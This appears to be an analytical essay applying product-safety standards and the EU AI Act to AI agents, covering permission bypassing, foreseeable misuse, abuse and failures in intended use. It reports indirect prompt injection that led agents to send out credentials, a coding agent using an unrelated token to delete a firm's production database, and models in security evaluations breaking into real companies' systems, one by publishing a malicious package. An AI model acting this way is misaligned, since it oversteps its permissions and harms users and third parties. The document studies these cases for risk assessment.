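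**Switching confirmations off.** Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in a larger share.

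Some of this may be a reasonable choice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings at the time required users to approve every action, so some may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is real supervision as long as they keep watching.

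**Users may grant wider permissions than the task needs.** By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that few of these rules were narrow. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, a design measure against a misuse that Anthropic could see in its own data.

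**Giving vague instructions.** In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another incident, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

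The log shows that vague requests cause trouble, but not how often. The closest figures come from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions and do not separate vague requests from clear ones.

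A vague request is also probably not misuse when the provider invites people to state goals in ordinary language. Unless the provider's instructions ask for more precision, a request such as "clean up old branches" is an intended use, even if it goes wrong.

**Setting tasks beyond the agent's competence.** There is little evidence on this. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. These people are the least able to notice when a task is beyond the agent's abilities. In the February study, Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Even if that is true on average, many users may still ask for too much. A machine's manual lists the largest workpiece it can take, but agents rarely come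 with an equivalent figure, and any such figure would change with each new model.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition broadly follows ISO's but differs in several ways.

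The Act replaces ISO's "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable", which is arguably a lower threshold and makes the definition partly circular. It does not mention good faith or lawfulness, which the CEN and CENELEC scheme uses to separate misuse from abuse. It also measures misuse against the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. A provider might argue that switching off confirmations falls outside the definition because it does not change what an agent is for, but a user who ignores the specified conditions still departs from the intended purpose.

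The Act's reference to other systems is the largest change from ISO's definition, under which misuse has to result from human behaviour. It means that misuse can occur without anyone deciding to misuse anything. Suppose a firm's mail system automatically forwards every message with an attachment to its AI travel agent, so that the agent can find receipts. Job applications also have attachments, so the agent begins to summarise and rank them. Nobody at the firm chose to use it for recruitment, but the provider could have foreseen the problem, because people buy office agents to connect them to mail systems.

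Claude Code can also hand parts of a task to subordinate agents, which receive the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Even a task the user never requested then looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates, while it is still recognisable as that agent's own choice, and checks the subordinate's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

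The addition makes the provider's job harder, since the provider does not control the other systems and cannot list them all. It can at least start with the connections it advertises. An outsider who plants instructions for an agent on a web page also involves another system, but is acting in bad faith.

### Four hard cases

A programmer uses a setting in a coding agent to turn off every confirmation, then leaves it running overnight. By morning the agent has overwritten a shared database. The programmer can argue that this was not misuse, because ISO defines misuse as use the designer did not intend, and the provider designed, named and documented this mode. ISO also lists a machine's operating modes among its use limits, so the manufacturer has to assess them whether or not this counts as misuse.

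The argument holds for the mode but not for everything people do in it. If a lathe has a mode for making adjustments with the guard open, an operator who runs full production in that mode is misusing the lathe. A provider can similarly restrict a mode without confirmations, for example to isolated computers with no valuable data, but it has to state the restriction. The command that disables Claude Code's prompts has the word "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it "unsafe in most situations". Users can learn from this that the mode is risky, but not where they may use it. The overnight run is foreseeable misuse if the provider sets a clearer limit, and otherwise closer to intended use than to misuse. The provider should assess it either way, because a quarter of sessions begin in this mode.

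An overnight run in auto mode, by contrast, is generally intended use. Anthropic recommends the mode for tasks lasting hours and cites a customer that runs research agents overnight. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, so a user who does not approve each step is now following the product's normal settings. The exception is high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which Anthropic still advises users to review themselves. It is easy to foresee that some users will misuse the mode by overlooking this advice, which comes at the end of a long article about working without interruptions.

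Suppose the product has no such setting, and the user downloads a small script that clicks "approve" automatically. The provider never intended this and may forbid it. Machinery standards have dealt with a similar problem. Apfeld and colleagues explain that the European standard on interlocks at the time required designers to prevent people from bypassing a device in a simple way, by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a key or a coin. A free script that many users share is as readily available as a coin, so the provider should expect it. A user who takes the agent's program apart and rebuilds it without the prompts has gone well beyond a simple bypass.

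In the third case, an accountancy firm forbids its staff to switch off confirmations, but an employee does so to finish a client's accounts before a deadline. Like the joiner who feeds in round stock to finish before the end of the day, she acts deliberately but in good faith, and pressure to keep the work going is on ISO's list. German firms' tolerance of defeated guards also suggests that an employer may not enforce its own rule. Her action is foreseeable misuse, and the provider can go beyond a printed warning by letting the firm's administrator lock the setting. If the employee had switched off the confirmations to hide payments to herself, she would have been acting in bad faith.

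A shopkeeper with no knowledge of tax asks a general office agent to prepare and file the shop's tax return, and the agent makes a mistake that any accountant would have noticed. If the provider advertised the agent for all office work and excluded nothing, the shopkeeper's ignorance does not make this misuse, because the request was consistent with everything the provider published. If the provider had clearly excluded tax returns, the same request would have been misuse. It would also have been foreseeable, because the people most likely to want this help are those who cannot check the result.

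### The hindsight objection

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. After a coding agent has deleted a company's data, for example, the steps that led there look obvious. A provider can therefore reasonably fear that any misuse that happens will be judged foreseeable. The fear is greater for agents than for a machine such as a spindle moulder, because users can type anything and the agent chooses its own steps, so there is no end to the misuses somebody could imagine.

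ISO says a risk assessment should draw on the accident, incident and malfunction history of the machine or similar ones, any record of damage to health, and the experience of people who use similar machines. This history should include incidents that harmed nobody, and ISO recommends talking to potential users where feasible. An investigator can then check which of these records existed when the provider released the product, and disregard how obvious the accident looks now.

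Approving requests without reading them easily meets this test. Once Anthropic had published its approval rates, no provider of a similar agent could call the habit unexpected. Even before that, a provider could have drawn on the German surveys, which described people who stop respecting a safeguard that interrupts them. ISO allows designers to compare similar hazardous situations on different types of machine if they know enough about both. By contrast, a provider would probably find no record of anyone using an office agent as a baby monitor by having it watch a video call all night, and little reason for anyone to do so, since baby monitors are cheap.

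The test is less help with a new kind of product because it has no history. Past incidents can show that a misuse is foreseeable, but their absence can't rule it out, because ISO does not accept a clean record as a sign of low risk. A critic could say that this brings back the hindsight problem. The incentive assessment in ISO 14119 partly answers this, because the designer records before release what users would gain from misuse. An investigator can compare that record with what happened. If the designer considered the obvious benefits and the misuse offered none of them, the provider has a good case that the misuse was not readily predictable.

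A provider need not do everything possible to prevent a misuse just because it is foreseeable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes matching the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. Under that approach, a trivial misuse may need no more than a line in the risk assessment, even if thousands of people commit it.

A more practical difficulty is that providers hold most of the evidence. The German insurers had to send inspectors into workshops, but a company that runs an agent can often count approvals from its own records. A provider that keeps no such records should not be able to claim ignorance, since ISO's test also covers what is known about similar products. The detailed figures are about programmers, though, and people may read a prompt more carefully when it asks to spend their own money, or they may approve it just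 as quickly. Providers of shopping and payment agents could find out before release by repeating Anthropic's experiment with a false payee in place of the dangerous command.

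## Deliberate abuse by users and outsiders

An AI agent may take the same steps for a clerk who mistakenly approves a payment to a false payee without reading it as for a clerk who set up the false payee to steal. The CEN and CENELEC scheme distinguishes the two cases by whether the clerk acted in good faith, and in most fields it lets the manufacturer disregard deliberate abuse such as the theft. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* defines abuse as intentional misuse by "the user, or any other party", which includes outsiders who interfere with someone else's product.

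### Why product safety leaves abuse out

The working group's only reason for the exclusion is that such uses are neither reasonable nor lawful. A fuller argument needs three premises:

1. The abuser acts in bad faith, so instructions and warnings are useless and the abuser has no claim to protection.
2. The harm is the abuser's choice, so the abuser is responsible for it.
3. The manufacturer cannot prevent abuse by design at a reasonable cost.

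A spindle moulder cannot detect that its user means harm, and the manufacturer may have sold it ten years before somebody uses it to injure a colleague. A guard that could stop a determined attacker would probably also stop the joiner from working, and the attacker could use a chisel instead. Criminal law deals with such people, and honest customers do not have to pay for precautions that would achieve little.

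### Bad faith, choice and cost

Bad faith is as common among people who abuse agents as among people who abuse machines, but it defeats only the abuser's own claim, not the claims of the victims. When someone abuses a machine such as a moulder, the victim is usually one person in the same room, whereas someone with an agent can defraud thousands of strangers who have never used the product.

Malicious intent is also hard to recognise. A request to look for weaknesses in a company's network reads the same whether it comes from the company's security team or from an attacker. But unlike a saw manufacturer, the provider of a hosted agent receives the request and can ask for proof of who is making it.

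The premise that harm results from the abuser's own choices is weaker for agents, because the abuser can state an aim and leave the work to the product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents substantially lower the barriers to cyberattacks for people with little technical expertise. The abuser is still guilty of the crime, but the provider may share responsibility, just as a locksmith who sold a lock that any key would open is not excused by the burglar's guilt.

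Providers can reply that attackers would manage without them, and evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly supports this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had caused incidents at organisations in several sectors using agent software written for testing defences. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale.

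An agent therefore mainly contributes labour. This is still a large contribution, because an attacker who needs less work per target can try a thousand organisations instead of ten, and will reach many victims they would otherwise have left alone. The NCSC may also expect the tools to matter more in future, judging by the title of its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

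Official warnings make the use of AI in cyberattacks foreseeable. In its annual review, the NCSC says it is highly likely that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). When the agency launched the review on 3 November, its head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A provider can no longer claim that nobody could have anticipated such attacks, and can exclude them only because they are unlawful.

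An agent can refuse a request, but whether it does depends on how its provider built it. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, assisted with offensive cyber operations "without pushback".

A provider that runs an agent on its own servers can also watch for abuse and close accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state used agents built on Claude. The model's refusals did not prevent the campaign, but Anthropic detected and disrupted it. Since many users share one model, the provider can build a safeguard once and apply it to all of them, but every abuser can also exploit the same gap.

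Gardhouse and colleagues point out that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm builds up over a long series of steps that each look innocent. Attackers can also avoid the provider's supervision. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. A reseller's customers use the reseller's account, so the provider can't easily tell whose requests it is answering.

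Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Their developer cannot watch what users do with them, close an account or recall a copy, so the most dependable time to act is before release. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

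| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Attackers could also still turn to DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Moonshot may therefore have prevented few attacks by acting alone. However, the cuts do not seem to have severely damaged the model's coding ability, because the released version scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A coding score for the uncut version would show how much ability was lost.

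### What the Code of Practice requires

EU law does not exclude abuse when it comes to the gravest harms. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. These are broadly the most advanced models, with effects that can spread across the EU market. Following the Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to guard against foreseeable harms.

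The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four risks that every provider following it must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Cyber offence:** it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.
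- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

Loss of control can happen without any abuser, but the other three risks mainly involve abuse. The descriptions of the weapons and cyber offence risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The Code thus assumes that such people exist and requires the provider to assess how much its model would help them. The provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the abuser chose to cause the harm.

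The procedure resembles the one in ISO 12100. The provider identifies the risks, writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. In the tests, the provider must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenario could. If a realistic abuser could remove the model's refusals, a refusal in a test is little evidence of safety. The provider must also give the model tools like those available to it in use, and test its safeguards against people trying to defeat them.

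Machinery designers have to expect that an operator may try to defeat a safeguard with a coin or a screw. Under the Code's requirements on model theft, AI providers have to plan for a much stronger adversary, because a thief who obtains the weights can bypass the provider's safeguards. Among other threats, they must plan for a criminal group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

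A provider may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must add measures and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Suggested measures include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. By contrast, manufacturers of woodworking machines such as spindle moulders do not have to keep a machine off the market because a criminal might use it effectively.

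These duties fall on the company that provides the model, which may not be the company that sells the agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, with obligations for each. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the model provider has far more leverage over misuse, because it decides when to release new capabilities, who can use them and which safeguards to build in. A small firm that builds a booking agent on somebody else's model usually cannot do any of this. It also makes sense for the model provider to fix a problem once if a thousand such firms use the same model.

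A model provider cannot foresee every tool that other companies will connect to its model. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code gives limited guidance on safeguards for models built into agents. Deployers of high-risk systems know more about these connections, but they mainly have to follow the instructions that come with the system.

Less serious crime is also largely outside these rules. Someone who uses an agent to cheat one pensioner creates none of the four specified risks. Providers must look for other systemic risks, but only those specific to the most advanced capabilities. Article 9 could cover such a fraud as foreseeable misuse only if the agent is high-risk.

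### Instructions planted by outsiders

An outsider can abuse someone else's agent by planting text in the web pages, emails or documents it reads, which the agent may then mistake for instructions. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions in a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to take a user's login details and code and send them elsewhere.

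Suppose a firm asks its AI travel agent to book a hotel. An outsider has planted an instruction in the hotel's web page, and the agent follows it, emailing copies of employees' passports to a stranger. The firm used the agent as intended, but the outsider abused it. Classifying an event as intended use, foreseeable misuse or abuse assumes that one person's conduct explains it, so this incident doesn't fit a single class. A provider that classifies it as abuse can leave it out of the risk assessment, even though the victim is a customer who followed the instructions for use.

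The provider therefore has to ask "whose act?" before it chooses a class. It can then classify each person's conduct separately, as in these examples:

| Event | The user's act | An outsider's act | A suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the agent to defraud customers | Abuse | None | Refuse the task and close the account |
| The agent obeys an instruction planted in a hotel's page | Intended use | Abuse | Limit what the agent can open and send |
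| The same happens after the user, against the manual, gave the agent access to every file | Foreseeable misuse | Abuse | Make narrow permissions the default |
| A thief gives the agent a task through a stolen account | None | Abuse | Check identity and let the owner recover the account |

In the hotel case, the provider owes the outsider no protection, but it still owes the firm the full protection due in intended use. Hostile web pages are part of a browsing agent's working conditions, much as sawdust is part of a moulder's. A warning would help little, because the user cannot see a hidden instruction and may not be looking at the page.

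Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's privileges outside the model. Ordinary software controls which files the agent can open and where it can send them, so a deceived model cannot exceed those limits. The travel agent might still try to send the passports, but it would fail if it had no access to the folder. Restricting privileges is closer to ISO's inherently safe design than to training the model to detect tricks, which fails when the model misses one.

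The AI Act already requires something similar. Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Gardhouse and colleagues think the article's list of attacks fits agents poorly, because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs rather than on harm that builds up over many actions. The general duty is broad enough to cover planted instructions, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that just books hotels is unlikely to be one.

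### The cost of treating too much as abuse

Defenders need many of the abilities that attackers want. The attack software that worries the NCSC was originally a tool for testing defences. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI is helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. An agent that refused every request about software flaws would slow this work, while attackers could switch to an open model that refuses less.

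A recital in the Code encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. Providers must also tell the EU's AI Office which topics a model is meant to refuse. This list does not show how often the model wrongly refuses a hospital researcher or a security tester, so providers should measure wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks. Giving vetted professionals wider access would avoid some of these refusals, although small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to get approval.

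Providers also have an incentive to classify good-faith errors as abuse, because abuse is the only class they can usually leave out of a risk assessment. Prohibited-use lists make this easier because departures from the rules count as "violations". Under the 2021 scheme, however, even a deliberate breach is not abuse if it was made in good faith.

The scheme's test of unlawfulness can be too strict. Suppose a clerk pastes customer records into an agent just to finish a report on time, knowing that this breaches data protection law. Read literally, the scheme classes this as abuse. The provider should assess it as foreseeable misuse, because many clerks will do the same.

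Automatic enforcement can make such errors worse. In the hotel example, the provider's records would show a customer's account sending passport copies to a stranger, which looks like data theft. If the provider closes the account without checking who was responsible, the firm loses its agent as well as its documents, and the closure doesn't affect the outsider, who has no account.

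## Failures when the agent is used as intended

A failure in intended use is harm that an agent causes even though the user followed the information supplied with it. This can happen because an agent chooses its own means to the user's goal, and it may choose a harmful method that nobody asked for. The classes of use in machinery safety all describe what people do with a product. They work for a spindle moulder, because the operator chooses every cut, but they don't cover harm that results from an agent's own choices.

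ISO 12100 requires designers to look for hazards in intended use as well as in foreseeable misuse. But when an agent fails during intended use, an investigator who asks only how the user behaved will record "intended use" without learning what went wrong.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI travel agent to cancel a duplicate hotel booking, and it cancels the whole conference. There are at least four possible explanations:

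- **Failure in intended use:** all the software works, but the agent mistakes two bookings with the same dates for duplicates.
- **User misuse:** the manual says that the agent cannot handle group bookings, and the manager gave it one.
- **Component fault:** a bug in the link to the hotel's system returns the wrong reference number.
- **An outsider's interference:** someone has planted an instruction to cancel in an email that the agent reads.

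The loss is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Fixing the link, for example, does not stop an agent from cancelling bookings it has not checked. Failures in intended use are hardest to distinguish from component faults, because a language model that picks a bad step has no broken part to replace. Carmakers already have a standard for this problem.

### Automated driving and ISO 21448

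A driver-assistance system can hurt people without anything breaking. The ISO 26262 series covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers functions that work as built but are not good enough to be safe. ISO lists failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and "unexpected behaviour due to decision making algorithm" among the causes of danger in fault-free systems, and considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

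ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in performance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that requirements have gaps because public roads are complex, and that performance has limits because sensors supply incomplete and noisy information. A lane-keeping system has an insufficient specification if its designers never considered the temporary lines at roadworks, and insufficient performance if its camera loses the lines in low sun. Either weakness can stay hidden until a triggering condition, such as the roadworks or the low sun, leads to dangerous behaviour.

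ISO also sorts the causes of hazardous events by the standard that deals with them. The right-hand column adds equivalents for AI agents.

| Cause in a vehicle | Where ISO deals with it | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical or electronic fault | ISO 26262 | A bug in the link to a booking system |
| Functional insufficiency, including in AI algorithms | ISO 21448 | Failure in intended use |
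| Poorly designed controls that confuse the user | ISO 21448 | A settings page that hides how much access a key gives |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | Approving actions without reading them |
| Attack on a security weakness | ISO/SAE 21434 | Instructions planted in a web page |
| Deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use | Outside ISO 21448 | Using the agent for fraud |

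ISO acknowledges that one could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but distinguishes the two because they require different countermeasures. Under ISO 21448, the designer tests the function in scenarios known to be hazardous, looks for unknown hazardous scenarios, and monitors the product on the road. Remedies include changing the system, restricting the function and handing control back to a person. An agent's provider could similarly block deletions outside a test environment, or make the agent stop and ask.

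The comparison has limits because ISO wrote the standard for series-production road vehicles. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". A carmaker can specify lane keeping in detail, but an agent's specification may amount to "do what the user asks", in which case almost any harmful step exposes a gap in it. The same paper finds that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its definitions depend on the term. This matters more for agents than for cars, because driving into a wall is always hazardous, while deleting a file may be what the user wants.

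### The PocketOS deletion

Car rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those firms relied on. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. It used the token to have Railway, the company's cloud host, delete a storage volume that held the production data. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion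 took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the latest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms, which could not see their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The permanent loss was much smaller than Crane's article suggests. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site disaster backups.

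Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane had created his token only to add and remove web domains, and he writes that every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both agree that a customer doing a small job could easily create a very powerful token without realising it.

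It is less clear why the agent used the key as it did. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns against treating this reply as insight into the agent's behaviour, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The command the agent sent is better evidence than its later explanation.

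Several people and companies made the deletion possible:

| Decision | Who made it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Set a routine task in the staging environment | PocketOS | Intended use |
| Left a powerful token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Other expected use, or foreseeable misuse if Cursor's instructions advised against it |
| Relied on backups in the same volume, although Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes them | PocketOS | At most, foreseeable misuse of Railway's service |
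| Made account-wide access the easiest choice for a new token | Railway | Design weakness: a confusing interface |
| Let programs delete a volume at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it | Railway | Design weakness: a missing safeguard |
| Relied on rules and guardrails that did not stop the command | Cursor | Design weakness in the agent |
| Released a model capable of taking this step unprompted | Anthropic | Performance insufficiency |
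| Deleted the volume without checking what it held | The agent | Failure in intended use |

On this evidence, the event as a whole was a failure in intended use. Railway's system carried out a valid command as its designers intended, so no component broke, and no outsider took part. In ISO 21448's terms, the insufficiency was that the agent would delete something it had not identified. The triggering condition was a credential mismatch while the agent had access to a powerful token.

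Cursor's account could change this assessment. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report contains no reply from either. Crane does not say whether he had to approve the agent's commands. If he had switched approval off against Cursor's advice, his conduct would be foreseeable misuse, but that would not make the agent's action any better.

Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and he complains that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A written rule for a model is like a warning label on a machine, which ISO 12100 ranks below every design measure and guard. Railway has since made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, which is a better remedy because it works whether or not the agent follows its rules.

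### The shop-keeping trials

Failures in intended use are not always dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month.

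Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and oversight tools, and a second agent acting as "CEO". Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

These losses were mostly failures in intended use, like the PocketOS deletion. Some customers manipulated the agent, but asking a shop for a discount is lawful and ordinary, and an agent that sells things has to cope with haggling. The deletion was more severe, so a provider who rated the risks by ISO 12100's method could reasonably accept the loss of a games console but not the loss of a customer's database.

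The difference between the two offices is more worrying than the money. The system did well with one group of customers but then badly with another, so good results in the provider's own building did not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. The stakes of running a shop can also rise quickly. Leib reports that the company Andon Labs has opened a shop in San Francisco whose agent controls both stock and hiring, and hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

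### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. A later search found a fourth incident.

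The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the instructions they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look.

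The three models in the first report behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
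- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It argued that the models had reasonably believed what they were told. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that view and judged the conduct misaligned. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by being willing to cause harm to finish the task. It also said it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

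The main evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, sometimes after editing what it sees. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

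The two models' failures suggest different insufficiencies. The specification was partly at fault for what Opus 4.7 did, since a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented much of it. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even with better information, which suggests that the insufficiency was in the model's own performance.

The open internet connection was a mistake by the people running the tests, but it cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online when the evaluators had given it internet access on purpose.

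Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and additional safeguards are running. The September judgement is more credible than the first because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic has also given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate. However, nobody told the PocketOS agent to attack anything, and it also used a credential it had not been offered to get past an obstacle.

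### How often agents exceed their task

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a controlled test with no solution inside the permitted scope, which is rare in ordinary tasks. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real system could be quite different.

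The original search gives a far lower rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But this rate is based on every run that could have reached the internet, including those in which the model had no reason to look for a way out. The search also missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and non-cyber tests, and found no further case as severe.

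Neither figure is a rate for everyday work, and good measurements of that rate are scarce. The closest are Anthropic's figures on unrequested harmful actions in flagged Claude Code sessions, but the share across all sessions is presumably much lower because flagged sessions are unusual. In the blog post *Poll*, programming specialist Sutter describes regular reports from many companies of agents that delete production data or act when told not to. These reports show that the PocketOS incident was not unique, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they leave out the tasks that went well.

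A useful study would randomly sample ordinary sessions, count the actions that went beyond the user's request, and record how many of those were destructive and how many were reversible. Even a very low rate could matter, because if an agent destroyed important data once in 100,000 tasks, a product handling a million tasks a day would do so ten times a day.

### The "user error" defence

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes without oversight. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the *Financial Times*, says the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim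 of a second outage.

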